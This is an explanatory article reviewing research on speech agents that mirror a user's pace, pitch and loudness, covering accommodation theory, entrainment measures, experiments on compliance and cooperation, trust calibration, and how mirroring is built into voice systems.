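# Vocal mirroring by speech AI and its effect on trust

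## What vocal mirroring is and what counts as trust

Vocal mirroring occurs when a voice agent (software that holds a spoken conversation) shifts its pace, pitch or loudness towards those of the person talking to it. People do the same with one another, mostly without noticing. Whether mirroring makes users trust an agent more depends on what the agent does with its voice and on what "trust" means, since researchers use the term for several different things.

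A caller whose flight leaves in two hours tells a speech agent, at about six syllables per second, that the airline's app has rejected her passport and that she has to check in now. The agent, which normally speaks at five syllables per second, replies that it can help and asks for her booking number. One version of the agent mirrors her by speeding up to 5.7 syllables per second. Another stays at five, as it would with any caller. An agent like this, whose voice does not change with the user's, is a static agent, and experimenters use it as a comparison. A third version slows down to 4.3, perhaps because its designers want to calm her. All three use the same words and offer the same help, so if she trusts one more than the others, the cause is its delivery.

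### Prosody

Prosody is the melody, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech, as distinct from its words. Agents most often mirror pitch, intensity and speech rate. Pitch is how listeners perceive the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate in hertz at which the speaker's vocal folds vibrate. Listeners hear intensity, measured in decibels, as loudness. Speech rate is the number of syllables per second.

*How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a systematic review of 24 studies by Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), gives an average speaking pitch of 100 to 120 Hz for men and 200 to 240 Hz for women, and a rate of about four to six syllables per second for English. *Potentially Inadequate Real-Life Speech Levels by Healthcare Professionals*, a study of how loudly hospital staff speak to older patients, takes 60 decibels as the median level of normal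 conversation. On a telephone, the user sets the volume, so only changes in loudness carry over, not the absolute level.

Individuals differ considerably from these averages. *Social evaluative implications of sensory adaptation to human voices* lists measurements for 20 young women who all spoke the same short sentence. Their average pitch ranged from 179 to 214 Hz, and their speech rate from 4.1 to 7.1 syllables per second. So a caller who speaks six syllables per second may be in a hurry or may always talk that fast, and one utterance isn't enough to tell which.

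The difference in pitch between men's and women's voices also complicates mirroring. An agent with a voice around 220 Hz cannot match a man who speaks at 110 Hz without sounding like a different speaker, but it can raise its pitch when he raises his. The standard measures distinguish between matching a value and following its changes.

### Three forms of entrainment

Pellegrino and colleagues (2024), in *Forms, factors and functions of phonetic convergence*, note that researchers speak of accommodation, alignment, entrainment or synchrony depending on the theory they hold. Accommodation is the broadest term and covers any adjustment of one's speech to a partner, whether towards the partner's way of speaking (convergence) or away from it (divergence). A speaker who does neither is maintaining. These terms come from communication accommodation theory, which explains such shifts by the social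 distance speakers want to keep. Overaccommodation is adjustment that goes further than the listener wants and that the listener hears as patronizing or mocking. Speech scientists prefer the term entrainment for movement they measure in recordings towards a partner's speech, and disentrainment for movement away from it.

Mirroring is narrower than any of these, because it covers only changes in the agent's voice toward the user's. Users may also adapt to the agent, so a recording in which two voices grow more alike does not reveal who adapted. In *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*, Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) recorded groups talking to an animated alien whose replies a hidden operator selected. Adults matched one another's pitch and loudness within a turn of the conversation but showed no such matching with the alien. In the family sessions, the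 difference in loudness between the children and the alien widened because the children grew louder while the alien's level stayed the same. This probably reflects the children's rising confidence more than any wish to sound unlike the alien.

Levitan and Hirschberg (2011) distinguished three kinds of vocal mirroring in *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions*, and most later work builds on these distinctions. Proximity means that two speakers' values for a vocal feature are close. Convergence, in their more technical sense, means that the values get closer as the conversation goes on; "growing similarity" is a less confusing name for it. Synchrony means that the values rise and fall together from turn to turn, even if they are far apart.

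The invented speech rates below, in syllables per second, show how synchrony can occur without proximity.

| Turn | Caller | Following agent | Gap to caller | Static agent | Gap to caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

The following agent speeds up and slows down with the caller by exactly the same amount, so its synchrony is perfect. But it is always 1.5 syllables per second slower than she is, so there is no proximity, and the gap never shrinks, so there is no growing similarity either. The static agent doesn't adjust to her at all, yet its average gap is only about 0.3 syllables per second because its fixed pace happens to be close to hers. Someone who measured only proximity would therefore mistake the static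 agent for the one that mirrors her.

To test for proximity between turns, Levitan and Hirschberg took the absolute difference between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the partner's next one, and compared it with the average difference from ten randomly chosen stretches of the same partner's speech. If neighbouring stretches are closer than random ones, the speakers are matching each other locally. To test for growing similarity, they correlated the size of the gap with time; a negative correlation means the gap is closing. To test for synchrony, they used Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, between neighbouring stretches, which runs from −1 (one value rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the values move in perfect step). They also expressed each value relative to the average for the speaker's gender, so that the usual pitch difference between men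 and women, such as 110 Hz versus 220 Hz, didn't count as a mismatch.

Levitan and Hirschberg studied twelve conversations between pairs of people who played cooperative computer games with a curtain between them. They found synchrony in every feature, but most of it was weak, with r at 0.47 for average intensity (loudness), 0.28 for average pitch and 0.15 for speech rate. Speakers' average intensity was closer to their partner's than to their own in another session. Their speech rate was closer to their own in another session, but still closer to their partner's than to a stranger's. An agent that copied every change, like the one in the table, would mirror far more tightly than these speakers did.

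A report that two speakers "entrained" deserves little weight unless it names the feature and the measure. *Measuring Prosodic Entrainment in Conversation* (Kruyt, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) applied twelve methods to the pitch of one set of recordings and found little consistency between the results. The researchers suspect that each method captures a slightly different kind of behaviour. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that speakers who begin far apart tend to yield evidence of convergence, while speakers who begin close together can appear to be maintaining or diverging. Speakers may also have already adjusted to the experimenter in a "neutral" recording made before the conversation. Experiments with a programmed agent avoid some of these problems because the programmer knows the rule by which the agent's voice changes.

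### Practices that resemble mirroring

A voice can resemble the user's from the start and never change. A company might give Scottish customers an agent with a Scottish accent, or deep-voiced customers a deep-voiced one. The similarity-attraction effect, people's tendency to prefer those who seem like themselves, is a reason to expect this to work. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners preferred agents with their own accent regardless of the agents' actual expertise. Unlike a mirroring voice, however, a permanently similar one would not slow down if the caller in the opening example calmed down halfway through.

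Voice cloning copies the sound of a particular person's voice, mainly its timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness. An agent could clone a caller's voice without matching her pace, or the reverse. Current software controls the two separately. *PRISM* (2026) describes a dialogue system whose speech synthesizer can clone a voice from a reference recording, while an optional later step stretches the timing and scales the loudness to fit the user's rhythm. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, report that as little as ten minutes of everyday recordings is enough to reproduce a social group's way of speaking, and that developers can then transfer those speech patterns to a different voice.

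The hardest case to separate is complementary adaptation, in which the agent responds to the user's voice without copying it. *ProsodyLM* (2025) gives the example of a user who feels low but answers "I am feeling good". A system that turns speech into text, writes a reply and reads it aloud would normally have only the cheerful words to work from. A speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio directly, can detect the unhappy tone and reply in a comforting one, whereas a mirroring agent would reply in the same unhappy tone. *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment* (Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that lowered its volume when users shouted, to get them to stop. This is disentrainment by acoustic measures, but its purpose is to calm the user, so it would be odd to group it with the divergence people sometimes use to signal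 coldness.

The third agent in the opening example, the one that slows down, belongs here if its designers meant to calm the caller. A listener couldn't tell that from a recording of its voice, because an agent that slowed down for an unrelated reason would sound the same.

An agent may also change pace for reasons other than the user's pace. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, by interrupting them. One of the models, Moshi, sped up sharply when it resumed speaking, while its pitch and average loudness fell. These changes were measured against Moshi's own speech before the interruption, so they don't show whether it had moved towards the speech of the person who interrupted. Establishing mirroring requires varying the user's speech and checking whether the agent's speech changes in the same direction.

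### Trust and its grounds

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so a caller who risks nothing is not in a position to trust. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, which is different from actually taking it.

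Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organizations, and they limited their definition to parties that the trusting person sees as acting of their own will. Users may differ on whether a voice agent does. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), drop this requirement and define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Gálvez and colleagues apply Mayer's definition directly to voice agents. This seems reasonable as long as one remembers that the caller is also vulnerable to the airline that uses the agent, and may trust one but not the other.

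In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust is based on how the trusting person perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an agent may be good at check-in but bad at refunds. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Trust also depends on the person's general readiness to trust, especially before they know anything about the other party.

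The agent's faster pace suggests at most that the system registers how the caller speaks. Ability is specific to a domain, so this is almost no evidence that the agent can fix a passport record. The faster pace may also be weaker evidence of benevolence in an agent than in a human clerk. A hurried customer may fairly take a clerk's quicker speech as a sign of concern, but the agent's may come from a line of code that runs for every caller. The change in pace seems to have little bearing on integrity.

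Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, and that benevolence becomes more important as the parties get to know each other. Their proposal was theoretical and concerned people. If it also holds for voice agents, researchers will learn little from a half-hour laboratory session about benevolence, the ground of trust that mirroring can most obviously affect.

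### Ratings, advice, compliance and attachment

Researchers cannot observe willingness, so they measure something related to it. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues divide the methods into rating scales, on which listeners say how trustworthy a voice sounds, and behavioural tasks such as the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to give a partner who may return a share. Lee and See explain why ratings and behaviour can disagree. Beliefs about an agent shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, while reliance, which includes acting on an agent's advice, is a behaviour that also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. For example, a caller may trust the agent but still ring a colleague because that is quicker.

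Even a good behavioural task measures a specific kind of trust. In the card game that Gálvez and colleagues used, players chose each turn which of two virtual helpers to ask for advice, and then had to follow it. The instructions said that one helper ran on a smarter algorithm, and players earned more money for more points. Their choices therefore show which helper they thought more able, but not whether they would have listened to either if they had been free to ignore both. The researchers deliberately did not measure trust in the helpers' benevolence or integrity.

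Compliance means doing what the agent asks, and it can occur without any trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people at work may cooperate with someone they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal, because nothing important is at stake, or because they have no alternative. The caller with the rejected passport may read out her card number because she has no alternative. If an experiment shows more compliance with a mirroring voice, the result matters in practice, but researchers need separate evidence to attribute it to trust.

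Attachment is an emotional bond with an agent that makes a person miss it or find it hard to give up. A person can feel attachment without trust, or trust without attachment. Someone may look forward every evening to talking with an agent whose facts they would always check, and someone else may rely on a navigation voice for years and feel nothing when they replace it. Mayer and colleagues use the word "attachment" in their account of benevolence, but they mean the trusted party's attachment to the person who trusts them. A user's bond with an agent runs in the opposite direction and is no evidence that the agent, or its maker, cares about the user's interests.

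### Calibrated trust

More trust is good only if the agent deserves it. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies this framework to AI agents, where the worry is often automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system even when contrary evidence is available.

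Trust also has to be calibrated to each subject within a single system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the airline's agent is right about departure times 95% of the time and about refund rules 60% of the time. If mirroring makes callers more likely to accept whatever it tells them, they gain a little on departure times and lose on refunds. Trust that differs between the two subjects, which Lee and See call functional specificity, would help them. But callers can't infer the difference in reliability from a voice that follows their pace equally well on both subjects. They could do so only if the agent's delivery also varied with how likely its answer was to be correct.

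The effect of mirroring on calibration also depends on how much users trust the agent to begin with. Some callers hang up on a reliable agent because it sounds mechanical. A mirroring voice could improve their calibration by leading them to trust the agent more, even though the voice carries no information about reliability. For callers who already believe everything the agent tells them, the same voice could only make calibration worse. Experiments seldom separate these groups. In the card game, the researchers programmed both helpers to give advice of equal quality, which is the right design for isolating the effect of the voice. A preference for one helper therefore could not have been a response to better advice, but the game also cannot show whether mirroring makes people better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

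## Why people match each other's voices and what follows when they do

People talking to each other for the first time tend to become more alike in pace, loudness and pausing, and often in wording and gesture. Some researchers think speakers converge to win approval and that listeners reward them for trying, while others think hearing a pattern of speech simply makes it easier to produce. The disagreement matters for voice agents because, if listeners' goodwill depends on what they think the speaker wants, it may disappear when the speaker is a program.

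### Communication accommodation theory

Howard Giles, a social psychologist, began to develop this theory in the early 1970s. At the time, linguists explained most changes of speech style by social norms, such as speaking formally to superiors and slowly to foreigners. Giles, in *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*, objected that if norms alone governed speech, the speaker would be a "sociolinguistic automaton". He proposed that people shift their speech towards or away from a partner's to express how they feel about that partner, often without realising it.

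In this theory, people converge mainly to win approval. People like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants to be liked makes himself sound more like the other person, and the more he needs approval, the more he should converge. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland cite experiments by Natale in which people with a greater need for social approval moved further towards their partner's loudness and pause length. The less powerful speaker also tends to converge more. Salespeople in Taiwan converged more towards their customers than the customers did towards them. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Ogay (2007) describe a study of the American talk-show host Larry King, who shifted his pitch towards high-status guests such as President Clinton, while lower-status guests shifted more towards him.

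Converging also makes a speaker easier to understand and predict, but it has drawbacks. A student who talks like his professor may feel that he has given up part of himself, and his friends may call him a traitor. Giles and his co-authors also acknowledge that practical goals sometimes explain convergence better than a wish for approval does. In Thailand, people who work with tourists learn the visitors' languages because their living depends on it. A company that programs an agent to mirror its callers is likewise motivated more by practical goals than by a wish for approval.

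Speakers adjust to the voice they expect, which may differ from the one they hear. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire studied pairs of unequal status who sounded alike at the start. The low-status speakers moved towards the faster, more standard speech that people associate with high status, the high-status speakers did the reverse, and the two ended up further apart. Expectations also affect what listeners hear. Giles and two colleagues played 73 people a poem read by a man with a lisp. Those who believed they were about to meet him, and that he was an academic from another university, heard less of a lisp and thought he sounded more like themselves. Matching an agent's measured pitch or speaking rate to a user's therefore doesn't guarantee that the user will hear the two voices as similar.

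### Divergence

If convergence shows approval, divergence should show a lack of it. Bourhis and Giles (1977), in *The language of intergroup distinctiveness*, tested this on adults who were learning Welsh and cared strongly about being Welsh. In a language laboratory, the learners answered survey questions, in English, from a man with a very English accent. After a neutral question, he challenged their reasons for learning "a dying language with a dismal future". Some learners added Welsh words to their replies, and one woman was silent before conjugating a rude Welsh verb into the microphone. The learners also answered in broader Welsh accents than they had used for the neutral question.

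The neutral question came before the insult, so the learners' growing familiarity with the interviewer might explain some of the change. But it's hard to see why familiarity would make their accents broader, and experiments in Belgium found something similar. Flemish students heard a French-speaking Belgian demean the Flemish in English. About half of them switched to Flemish in reply, but only when the investigator had stressed both sides' group membership and the students had known from the start that the speaker was hostile to their cause. Nearly all switched when the speaker delivered the insult in French. Giles explains that people take satisfaction in belonging to a distinct group, and that an insult threatens this satisfaction.

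Moving away from a partner's speech can also be friendly or useful. Giles describes job applicants whose accent moves towards the interviewer's while they keep a respectful manner that differs from his. Giles and Ogay describe a professor who speaks softly so that a loud student will quieten down, which is complementary adaptation in the sense used earlier. Reichel, Mády and Cole (2018), in *Prosodic entrainment in dialog acts*, cite a study that measured how far speakers adjusted, regardless of direction. This measure was more closely associated with perceived engagement and encouragement than one that separated movement towards a partner from movement away. Perhaps people value responsiveness, and copying is just one way of showing it.

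### How listeners judge the motive

Giles, Taylor and Bourhis studied what listeners reward when a speaker adapts to their way of speaking. English-speaking Canadian students who also spoke French heard a French-speaking Canadian describe a harbour scene, which they had to draw. They knew that he spoke both languages and had chosen which to use. One group heard him speak only French, another a mixture, a third fluent English with a French accent, and a fourth halting English with pauses and mistakes. The fourth group found him the most considerate, and more of them used French when they then recorded a description for him than in any other group.

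So the clumsy attempt earned more goodwill than the fluent one, apparently because it showed more effort. A follow-up by Simard, Taylor and Giles found that motive also mattered. Listeners responded warmly when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers, and less warmly when they thought circumstances had forced him to switch. In this theory, listeners consider whether the speaker could converge, how hard he tried, and what outside pressure he was under.

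The same reasoning can excuse a speaker who doesn't converge. An American friend of Giles's moved to Montreal and kept his US number plates for a few months. French-speaking petrol station attendants were kind about his lack of French. Once he had Quebec plates, they assumed he was an English-speaking Canadian and took his English as an insult.

Giles was writing about people, so applying his theory to the airline's speech agent is extrapolation. The agent speeds up for a hurried caller because a company wrote that rule, and matching her pace takes no effort. If she knows this and thinks about it, then under accommodation theory she has little reason to feel the gratitude she might feel towards a clerk, although she may credit the designers with some consideration. A static agent may lose little by keeping its usual pace, since callers don't expect a machine to adjust, just as the attendants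 didn't expect a visitor to know French. But if most agents come to mirror their callers, one that doesn't may start to sound rude.

### Overaccommodation

Speakers can converge too much. Giles and Smith (1979), in *Accommodation theory*, looked for the best amount of convergence. According to Gálvez and colleagues, listeners found a speaker patronizing when he converged on pronunciation, speech rate and message content at the same time. The experiment concerned how many aspects of speech a speaker adjusts, so it does not directly show how closely an agent should copy any one of them. It does suggest that designers should consider how many aspects an agent matches at once. A language model already fits the content of its answers to the user, so if it also adopts the user's pace and accent, it converges on all three aspects.

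Giles and Ogay attribute such reactions to listeners' expectations. Listeners judge how much adjustment is appropriate from social norms and stereotypes about the speaker's group, and they dislike a speaker who adjusts more than that. They may even distrust a foreigner who speaks their language with native-like fluency. We cannot infer from this what people expect of a machine, and their expectations probably differ between a bank's telephone line and a companion app.

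The best-known form of overaccommodation is the way some younger people talk to older ones. *Patronizing young and elderly adults* defines patronizing talk as inappropriate changes in speech based on stereotypes of incompetence and dependence, and reports that older people see it as a problem whether or not they live in institutions. Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with groups of elderly residents regardless of what each resident could do. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, while others with much lower abilities found it nurturing.

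A mirroring agent follows the speaker's actual voice, so it should be less prone to this mistake than an agent that guesses the speaker's age and switches to a slow, loud voice. But a man who speaks slowly after a stroke may not want the agent to match his pace, and he may take it for mockery. To avoid this, a designer would have to decide which features of a voice are a manner of speaking and which are a difficulty that the agent should not copy.

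### Automatic alignment, unconscious mimicry and similarity

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed an explanation that needs no social motive: hearing a word or a way of speaking activates it in the listener's mind, which makes her more likely to use it when she speaks. Schweitzer and Walsh, in *Exemplar Dynamics in Phonetic Convergence of Speech Rate*, describe a related mechanism, in which speakers store examples of what they have just heard and draw on the most recent ones when they speak. Giles, in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, describes a woman, the partner of one of the chapter's authors, who could only whisper for a time and was surprised that people whispered back. They had no reason to lower their voices, and it seems unlikely that they were all seeking her approval.

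In a study by Schultz, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), *Speech rates converge in scripted turn-taking conversations*, participants read scripted dialogues with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and spoke either fast or slowly. The participants' speech rates moved towards the partner's, even though the script fixed every word. This shows that one person's pace can change another's. Whether being copied makes a person trust the copier more is a separate question.

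Alignment can't be wholly automatic, however. Reichel and colleagues analysed 4,011 stretches of speech from people solving picture puzzles, sometimes together and sometimes against each other. How much the players aligned depended on whether they were cooperating and on what the speaker was doing, such as explaining, asking or agreeing. In the cooperative games, they aligned most in common kinds of utterance in which the speaker had knowledge to give, although the researchers had expected less alignment when speakers spoke with authority. A reflex that responded only to sound should not have varied in this way. Reflex alone also can't easily explain why the adults described earlier matched one another's loudness and pitch but not those of an animated alien. Some researchers therefore favour a hybrid view, in which speakers align by default but can strengthen or suppress the tendency.

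In Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh's 1999 experiments, people copied a stranger's gestures and mannerisms without meaning to, and they reported liking a stranger more when the stranger had copied theirs. In later work by van Baaren and colleagues, diners left larger tips for a waitress who mimicked them. These experiments varied the mimicry deliberately, so they are better evidence of cause than most research on voices. But it is an assumption that matching someone's pitch has the same effect as matching their posture. The effect is also fragile. Bailenson and colleagues found in 2008 that people who noticed the mimicry judged the mimic less warm and less trustworthy.

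Giles built his theory partly on the similarity-attraction effect, but the effect can also be applied on its own. If people like whatever resembles them, it shouldn't matter whether a voice moved towards theirs or was close to begin with. For the speech rates in the previous section's table, similarity-attraction therefore predicts that the caller will prefer the static agent, whose pace is closer to hers, over the one that follows her. However, prestige can outweigh resemblance. Giles and Kathryn Farrar had an interviewer ask housewives on a lower-middle-class estate in the London region to fill in a questionnaire. The women wrote 49% more when she spoke with a standard accent than when she used a mild London one, which was presumably closer to the way many of them spoke.

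Each explanation implies something different for an agent that mirrors. The predictions below are inferences, since the theories concern people.

| Explanation | What could raise trust | If the user knows it is a machine | If the user notices the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation theory | The belief that someone made an effort for her | Weaker effect, unless she credits the designers | Depends on the motive she sees in it |
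| Automatic alignment | An easier, smoother conversation | Little change | Little change |
| Unconscious mimicry | Liking whose cause she doesn't know | Little change | Weaker effect, or distrust |
| Similarity-attraction | The closeness of the two voices | Weaker effect if "machine" outweighs the likeness | Little change |

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some users only that they are talking to a machine, and others that the machine also copies their voices. If knowing it was a machine were enough to remove the benefit, that would favour accommodation theory. If the benefit disappeared only when users also knew about the copying, unconscious mimicry would be the better explanation. If it survived both messages, that would point to alignment or similarity. The result would also matter for disclosure laws, because requiring companies to identify their agents as machines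 may do little if people respond to a copied voice without thinking about whose it is.

### Matching in recorded conversations

In *Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment and Social Behavior*, Levitan, Gravano and colleagues (2012) reused recordings of the computer games in which Levitan and Hirschberg had measured synchrony. In each of 168 short tasks, one player described where an object was on her screen and the other tried to put it in the same place. Five annotators listened to every task and answered yes-or-no questions about the speakers. The researchers analysed four of these questions: whether a speaker was encouraging the partner, trying to be liked or trying to dominate, and whether the conversation was awkward. They correlated the number of yes answers with how similar the two voices were during the task.

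Speakers whose average loudness was closer to their partner's seemed more encouraging, both in mixed pairs (r = 0.36) and in pairs of men (r = 0.39). A correlation of 0.36 means that closeness accounts for about 13% of the variation in the judgements. In pairs of women, the link was weaker, at 0.24 for maximum loudness. In mixed pairs, speakers whose average pitch was closer to their partner's also seemed to be trying harder to be liked (r = 0.26). Speech rate had no significant link with any of the four judgements.

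Some results were the opposite of what accommodation theory predicts. When speakers matched in jitter, the small irregularities of pitch that make a voice sound rough, their conversations seemed more awkward (0.23 in pairs of women and 0.17 in mixed pairs). Annotators also tended not to prefer speakers they thought were trying to be liked. If matching makes an agent sound eager to please, some users may like the agent less.

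Levitan and colleagues tested 96 correlations, covering four social judgements, eight vocal features and three kinds of pair, and report sixteen as significant. Chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% level, so some of the sixteen are probably real, but any single weak correlation could be an accident. The 168 tasks also came from only twelve pairs of speakers, which makes the results less certain than the number of tasks suggests. Matching was more closely related to smooth turn-taking than to the social judgements. Pairs of men who were closer in average loudness left shorter gaps between turns (0.57), as did pairs of women who were closer in speech rate (0.39), but mixed pairs showed no such link. This is roughly what one would expect if matching makes conversation easier.

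That study did not require anyone to trust anyone else, but Manson, Bryant and Gervais (2013) came closer to testing trust in *Convergence of speech rate in conversation predicts cooperation*. They put 105 students into 35 groups of three strangers of the same sex and let them talk about anything for ten minutes. Each student then played an unannounced game with each of the other two. A player could keep three dollars or transfer them to the other person, who would receive six. If both transferred, each got six dollars. If only one did, that player got nothing and the other got nine. Keeping the money earns a player more whatever the other does, but many people prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Transferring therefore reflects something like trust, though a generous player might transfer without expecting anything back.

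The researchers measured each student's pitch, variation in pitch and speech rate in three five-second clips, from the beginning, middle and end of the conversation. They calculated whether the gap between the two speakers had narrowed or widened. Students in pairs whose speech rates grew closer were more likely to transfer the money (p = 0.02). The odds ratio was 0.57 for growing apart, or about 1.75 for growing closer. If half of the students cooperated at average convergence, about 64% would cooperate when convergence was one standard deviation stronger.

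In this study, convergence in pitch had no significant relation to cooperation, and the trend was for players to cooperate more when their pitches grew apart. Variation in pitch had no relation to cooperation either. Students who converged in speech rate did not rate each other as warmer or more competent. Matching in the use of small words, such as pronouns and articles, went with better ratings but not with more cooperation. If similarity built trust by making people like each other, the same kind of matching should have affected both ratings and cooperation.

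Manson and colleagues were surprised that the matching of small words didn't predict cooperation, because earlier researchers had linked it to successful hostage negotiations and lasting romantic relationships. They suggest that their students had no reason to look for a cooperative partner, since they didn't know a game was coming. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. They also tested eight measures of matching or shared laughter against cooperation in the full group. If none of the eight were related to cooperation, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. Speech-rate convergence remained linked to cooperation (p = 0.04) when they allowed for other influences they had identified, such as the wealth of the area where a student grew up, but this finding needs to be replicated before it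 is relied on.

The two studies don't confirm each other. Loudness gave the clearest results in the computer games, but Manson and colleagues didn't measure it. Speech rate was the only vocal feature that predicted cooperation among the students, but it wasn't linked to the annotators' judgements of the game players. *The Cooperation Link* describes matching's association with liking and trust as well established, but the study it cites for liking compared people's wording. The evidence from human conversation is thinner and less consistent for voices.

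### Speech rate and requests for help

David Buller and Kelly Aune ran experiments in which they controlled the speaker's pace. In *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity on Compliance* (1988), they tested whether accommodation could explain why people who differ in their skill at reading voices respond differently to the tone of a request. Giles and colleagues report that slow and fast talkers who heard a man speak at their own pace found him more intimate and more "immediate", meaning his manner suggested closeness. They were also more likely to volunteer the help he asked for than people who heard him at a different pace from their own.

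Their later experiment, reported in *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance* (1992), had a weaker result. They presented nine speech rates to find out which ones people preferred, and four requests for help that ranged from unacceptably slow to unacceptably fast. A speaker whose pace resembled the listener's again seemed closer and more sociable, but similarity had no direct relation to whether people complied. Those who felt more closeness complied more, so similarity may have increased compliance indirectly by making people feel closer to the speaker.

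An indirect effect of this kind can be very small. If similarity correlates with felt closeness at 0.3, closeness correlates with compliance at 0.3, and similarity affects compliance only through closeness, then similarity would correlate with compliance at only 0.09. Researchers would need nearly a thousand participants for a good chance of detecting that. The link between closeness and compliance is also open to doubt, because the experimenters controlled the speaker's pace but not how close people felt to him. People who were already inclined to help may have rated him more kindly. Giles and Ogay, who cite another experiment by Buller's group, state without qualification that similar speech rates increase compliance, which is too confident given the null result of 1992.

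Buller and Aune's explanation also has little to do with trust. They proposed that closeness creates an obligation to help, but a person can feel obliged to help someone whose advice she would never take. The speakers in their experiments talked at a set pace that happened to be near the listener's or far from it, so the experiments tested the effect of resemblance. They did not test what is added when an agent keeps adjusting its voice as the user's changes.

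Soliz and Giles reviewed 149 articles on accommodation from 1973 to 2010 and combined the results of 76 of them, with 18,382 participants, in a meta-analysis. They related kinds of accommodation, including reluctant accommodation and the failure to accommodate, to outcomes such as the quality of contact between people and their sense of solidarity. This much research is good evidence that accommodation is a useful concept for studying relationships. But the concept is so broad that a designer can't use an average across these studies to predict what would happen if an agent raised its pitch by ten hertz.

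### Why matching may not be the cause

In most of this research, people who matched each other also differed in some other way from people who didn't. In an invented example, 50 of 100 pairs of strangers pay close attention to each other. Of the attentive pairs, 80% converge in pace and 80% cooperate afterwards. Of the inattentive pairs, 20% converge and 20% cooperate. Within each group, convergence makes no difference to cooperation. Yet an observer who didn't know which pairs were attentive would find that 68% of the pairs that converged cooperated, against 32% of the rest, and might conclude that matching builds trust. Manson and colleagues, whose participants conversed freely, acknowledge that their design can't establish a cause.

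Liking may also lead people to match each other's voices. Accommodation theory makes this likely, since it holds that people converge towards those whose approval they want. Schweitzer and Lewandowski, in *Convergence of Articulation Rate in Spontaneous Speech*, examined 46 German conversations and found that speakers tended by default to diverge from their partner's preceding pace, but that whether they converged or diverged depended on how much the two liked each other. If liking leads people to match, a study that measures both at the end of a conversation will find them correlated even if matching has no effect on liking.

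To show that matching causes trust, researchers have to assign it, preferably at random. That is difficult with human partners. Manson and colleagues cite a study by Pardo and others in which speakers were told to imitate their partners covertly. Their pronunciation often converged, but their speech rates diverged at the same time. An actor concentrating on copying a voice may also change his warmth, hesitations or word choice, and listeners could be responding to any of these. With a programmed voice, researchers can vary the pace and keep everything else the same.

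Even a proven effect of voice matching between people might not carry over to machines. If people tend to match the voices of those they like, then a stranger's matching is weak evidence that he likes the person he is talking to, but an agent's matching is no such evidence if it matches every caller.

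## How a voice agent matches its user

Early mirroring agents measured how far the user's voice had moved from its usual level, then moved the synthetic voice by the same percentage. Newer voice models can learn during training to adapt to a user's voice without such a rule, which makes mirroring harder to detect and to switch off. Their developers say little about mirroring and mostly describe agents that calm an upset user or slow down when asked.

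### Adding mirroring to a text-based system

Older voice agents were chains of separate programs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice this way. The model that wrote the reply received only a transcript, so such an agent could not match the caller's pace, pitch and loudness unless its designers found another way to pass them on.

*Implementing acoustic-prosodic entrainment in a conversational avatar* (Levitan, Beňuš and colleagues, 2016) describes a way for a voice agent to match its user's speech. While the recognition software transcribes the user's turn, a second program measures its average pitch and intensity. The system calculates the speech rate by counting syllables in either the transcript or the recording. It then adds tags to the text of the reply that make the speech synthesizer speak faster, higher or louder. Measuring takes less time than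 transcribing, so the user doesn't have to wait longer for an answer.

Pace, pitch and loudness are hard to change separately. When the researchers altered the pace of finished audio, the pitch sometimes moved by tens of hertz. When they used tags to change the pace, the pitch moved by less than ten hertz. Changing the pitch with tags altered the loudness by up to three decibels. So an agent built to mirror only pace may also change its pitch a little, and an experimenter who attributes any effect to pace alone could be wrong.

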